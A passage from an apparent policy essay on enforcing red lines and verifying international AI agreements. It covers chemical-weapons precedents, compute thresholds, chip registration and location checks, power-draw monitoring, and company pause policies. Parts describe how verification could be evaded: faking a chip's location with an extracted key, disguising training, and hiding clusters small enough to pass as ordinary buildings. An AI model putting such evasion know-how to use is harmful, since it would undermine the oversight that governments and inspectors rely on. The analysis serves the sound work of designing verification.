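A missile strike on Syria in January 2023 would not have protected anyone in Douma, which the government had by then held for almost five years. Other penalties lose less of their value when they are delayed. In April 2021, after the finding on Latamneh and a deadline that Syria missed, the Convention's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any member. Prosecutors can also use a finding many years after an attack.

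Some of the delay was avoidable, because the OPCW team did not exist when the attacks took place. But even the finding on Khan Shaykhun took more than six months, and President Trump had ordered a strike within three days of the attack. A standing body is therefore more useful for sanctions and trials than for a quick military response. If an intelligence recursion took only months, a finding that slow might arrive after it was over.

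### Treat a refused inspection as a crossing

It is much easier to establish whether inspectors got into a building than what was inside it. Brewer and Miller therefore proposed that the United States treat a refusal of inspection by Iran as a crossing in itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to write such a rule for AI. An agreement could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the main limit, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or it could make the refusal a separate violation. Making it a separate violation avoids the need to guess what the state was hiding, which a presumption may get wrong.

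A penalty for refusing inspections can also make refusal stronger evidence of guilt. Suppose that without a penalty nine in ten guilty states would refuse, as would five in ten innocent ones, which have ordinary secrets to protect. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, and an observer who started at even odds should put the chance of guilt at 64 per cent. If a penalty cuts refusals among innocent states to one in twenty, while guilty states refuse as often as before, the ratio rises to 18 and the chance of guilt to 95 per cent.

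Punishing a state for refusing inspections works only if an innocent state would lose less by admitting inspectors than by accepting the penalty. Iran since June 2025 is a hard case, because inspections could help an attacker find its uranium. Punishing Iran for refusing might then make it more determined to refuse. An AI laboratory might fear that inspectors would steal its models, which could be worth more than any fine.

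The rule must also define refusal. In 2013 Syria invited UN inspectors to one site, saying they could come within 24 hours, but kept them out of the others. An agreement could set a deadline for access and list the rooms and records inspectors may see. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, with a timetable in hours, and the accused has no right to refuse. But a clear rule on access does little if governments are reluctant to invoke it, and no member asked for such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

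### Publish the standard of proof

A government could also announce how sure it must be before it acts. If the White House had said in August 2012 that it would respond to an 80 per cent probability of a chemical attack, it could hardly have asked for an "airtight" case eight months later without explaining the change. A single figure for every response would be a mistake, though, because requesting information requires much less proof than going to war.

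Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings under an AI agreement, in rough order of severity. The inspecting side could ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission like those that have handled such questions in arms control. It could then investigate a particular company or site more closely. The IAEA sometimes responds to an unclear finding by recounting all the nuclear material in a plant, which is slow and expensive. After that, the inspecting side could ask for more intrusive checks, including direct inspection of the accused side's code. In extreme cases, it could demand that the accused side switch off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation. It could also apply part of a penalty.

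The threshold formula shows how the availability of a mild response changes the case for a severe one. In the same notation, the average value of a response is

pB − (1 − p)F − K

and the best response is the one with the highest value. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Response | Benefit (B) | Added harm if mistaken (F) | Cost either way (K) | Best when the probability of a crossing is |
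|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.38 |
| Demand a pause | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.70 |
| Attack | 10 | 6 | 3 | Above 0.70 |

If attack were the only possible response, it would be worthwhile when the probability of a crossing was above 0.56. With milder responses available, that threshold rises to 0.70, because a pause brings part of the benefit at much less risk. A graded list of responses therefore gives an innocent state more protection from attack. It also makes inaction harder to excuse, since an official who is 50 per cent sure of a crossing can no longer say that the evidence is too weak for any response.

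Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to stop a state from committing one large violation through many small, ambiguous ones, which resembles what Syria did with chlorine. Suppose the evidence gives a 40 per cent chance that a government carried out each of ten small attacks. Another government that had to be 80 per cent sure of guilt in each attack would never respond, while one that imposed 40 per cent of the penalty each time would have imposed the equivalent of four full penalties by the tenth. If the doubts about the ten attacks were independent, the chance that the accused was innocent of all of them would be 0.6 per cent. But the doubts often have a common source, for example when the same few people collected all the samples.

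Publishing the standard tells violators how much evidence they can safely leave behind. The government also makes its own estimate, so it could report 75 per cent to avoid an 80 per cent trigger. Leaving the estimate to an outside body would reduce that temptation but bring back the delays.

### Draw the line at something countable

Researchers at MIRI, which had recommended an early line on advanced chips, later drafted a treaty based on the idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept at a monitored site.

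The limit on clusters supports the limits on training. At a typical rate of about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. A group with a cluster that is allowed to go unmonitored could therefore break the lower limit but would struggle to reach the upper one.

The exact figures are arbitrary in Altman and Miller's sense, since nothing special happens at 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and say they therefore chose a cautious figure. Developers had already exceeded it with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and neither model is a superintelligence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four set a limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations,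 a thousandfold difference.

A numerical limit makes it harder for a government to say that it does not know what happened, but easier to say that a small excess is not worth a war. It would also stop a good deal of harmless work. Developers keep learning to build better models with less computing, so the limit would become too high over time. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well, but violations of that rule can't be counted, and they would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce it.

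A cap on how much computing power each side owns would be the simplest line to check. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would only have to look for undeclared clusters, not determine what the chips were doing. Nobody would need to argue about whether a piece of work counted as training. The cap would be expensive because it would also apply to chips used to answer customers' questions, and it would depend entirely on finding hidden computers.

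### From the factory to the record of a computation

A limit on training requires more verification. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what the owner says it is, and that no undeclared work is taking place in known or hidden data centres.

The process would begin with registering advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all the processors and three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to build a unique identifier into every chip and enter it in an international register, but says engineers still need to study whether this is feasible. Owners would have to declare the chips they already had. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could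 trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Inspectors would then need to know that each registered chip was still where its owner said. A trusted server could send the chip a question and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. They also note that such checks may reveal only the chip's general location, which could matter to a state that fears an attack on its data centres.

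A chip that stopped responding, or responded too slowly, would prompt a visit. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend that American export controls use cheap remote checks all the time and send inspectors where something looks wrong. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register, but they would also have to test the machines. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers had shown inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the men had posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors could also ask an owner, at short notice, to send back a few randomly chosen chips.

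All this shows where the chips are. To show what they did, the owner would declare each large computation and hand over a digital fingerprint of the code and data, so that it could not change its account later. A device on the cables would record the traffic going in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design for this device that both sides could trust, though it is so far only a schematic. Inspectors would then repeat a random sample of the declared work on computers that both sides had secured, and check whether the results matched. Electricity meters could help them judge whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done.

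Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the power draw of Nvidia A100 chips. They calculated that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's whole declared capacity. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the most that could go undetected fell to about 6 per cent of capacity. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 6 per cent would still be enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations in about seven weeks.

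Software can also try to recognise training from a chip's behaviour. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), this worked when the owner cooperated, but nobody had tested it systematically against an owner who tried to cheat. Kimpson (2026) has since done so in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recording a chip's electric current during permitted work and having software flag anything that looked different. The software caught almost all the disguised training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a single chip and a very small model, and the disguises were not designed to beat this detector. The method can also fail without warning if the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like.

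An alarm of this kind means the chip did something undeclared, which might be an innocent mistake. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before anyone could act on them.

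| Part of the system | In use or tested by late 2026 | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Export filings; tracing of chips to their owners | An international register of every advanced chip |
| Location | Checks of shipping papers | Timed replies as a routine check |
| Inspection | Site visits under export controls | Permanent access under an AI treaty |
| Records of computation | Power and current measurements on single chips | Trusted recorders and repeated work across a large cluster |

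Baker and colleagues expect that states determined to cheat could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Hidden clusters are the weakest point. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s, because these need large cooling plants that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. If a state worked hard to hide a cluster, investigators could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. These estimates come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

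How much this matters depends on where the limit is set. The table shows how long a hidden cluster running at the rate used above would take to reach three of the proposed limits.

| Hidden H100 chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

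Only a very large hidden cluster could exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations in a reasonable time, but a cluster small enough to pass for part of a hospital could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in a month. An early line is therefore easier to enforce if it covers chipmaking, because there are few factories to watch, but harder if it covers small training runs. As developers learn to do more with less computing, negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

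### Act when nobody can rule out a crossing

Under most red lines, doubt about whether the line has been crossed favours the accused. A rule can instead require action unless someone shows that the line has not been crossed. AI developers have begun to apply such a rule to themselves.

OpenAI rates its models by how much harm they could do and requires extra protection at the "High" and "Critical" levels. On 5 February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so at a launch. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for that conclusion, the paused work could have continued under weaker controls for another 25 days. OpenAI began releasing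 Astra on 3 September, in a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

The threshold formula shows why a company can act on so little evidence. If extra controls would prevent a harm of 100, and F and K are both 2, the controls are worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing is above about 4 per cent. OpenAI could also keep testing Astra, with safeguards switched off if necessary, and could resume the work if the company turned out to be wrong.

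A rival government, by contrast, cannot run the tests or undo an air strike. It also cannot rule out a dangerous project in any large building it has not entered, so a rule requiring it to attack in such cases would have it attacking almost all the time. In November 2026 the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted uranium, and it probably won't be able to while Iran keeps inspectors out. The American case against Iraq in 2003 depended partly on the same reversal of the burden of proof, since it left Saddam Hussein to prove that he had no weapons.

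An agreement could use the rule more safely if the automatic response were mild and reversible. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check reliably, and inspectors would make sure the chips stayed off. Nobody would need to prove that the chips had been misused. Owners would have a strong reason to make their chips easy to check, because they would earn nothing from chips that were switched off. However, the economic loss could be very large, and the rule would not affect hidden chips.

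A rule of this kind also depends on the commitment of whoever adopts it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that stops alone may fall behind, and a government would face the same pressure. Anthropic could change its policy without anyone's consent, whereas a government that had accepted such a rule in a treaty would have to withdraw from the treaty or break it, and the other members would at least know that it had stopped complying.
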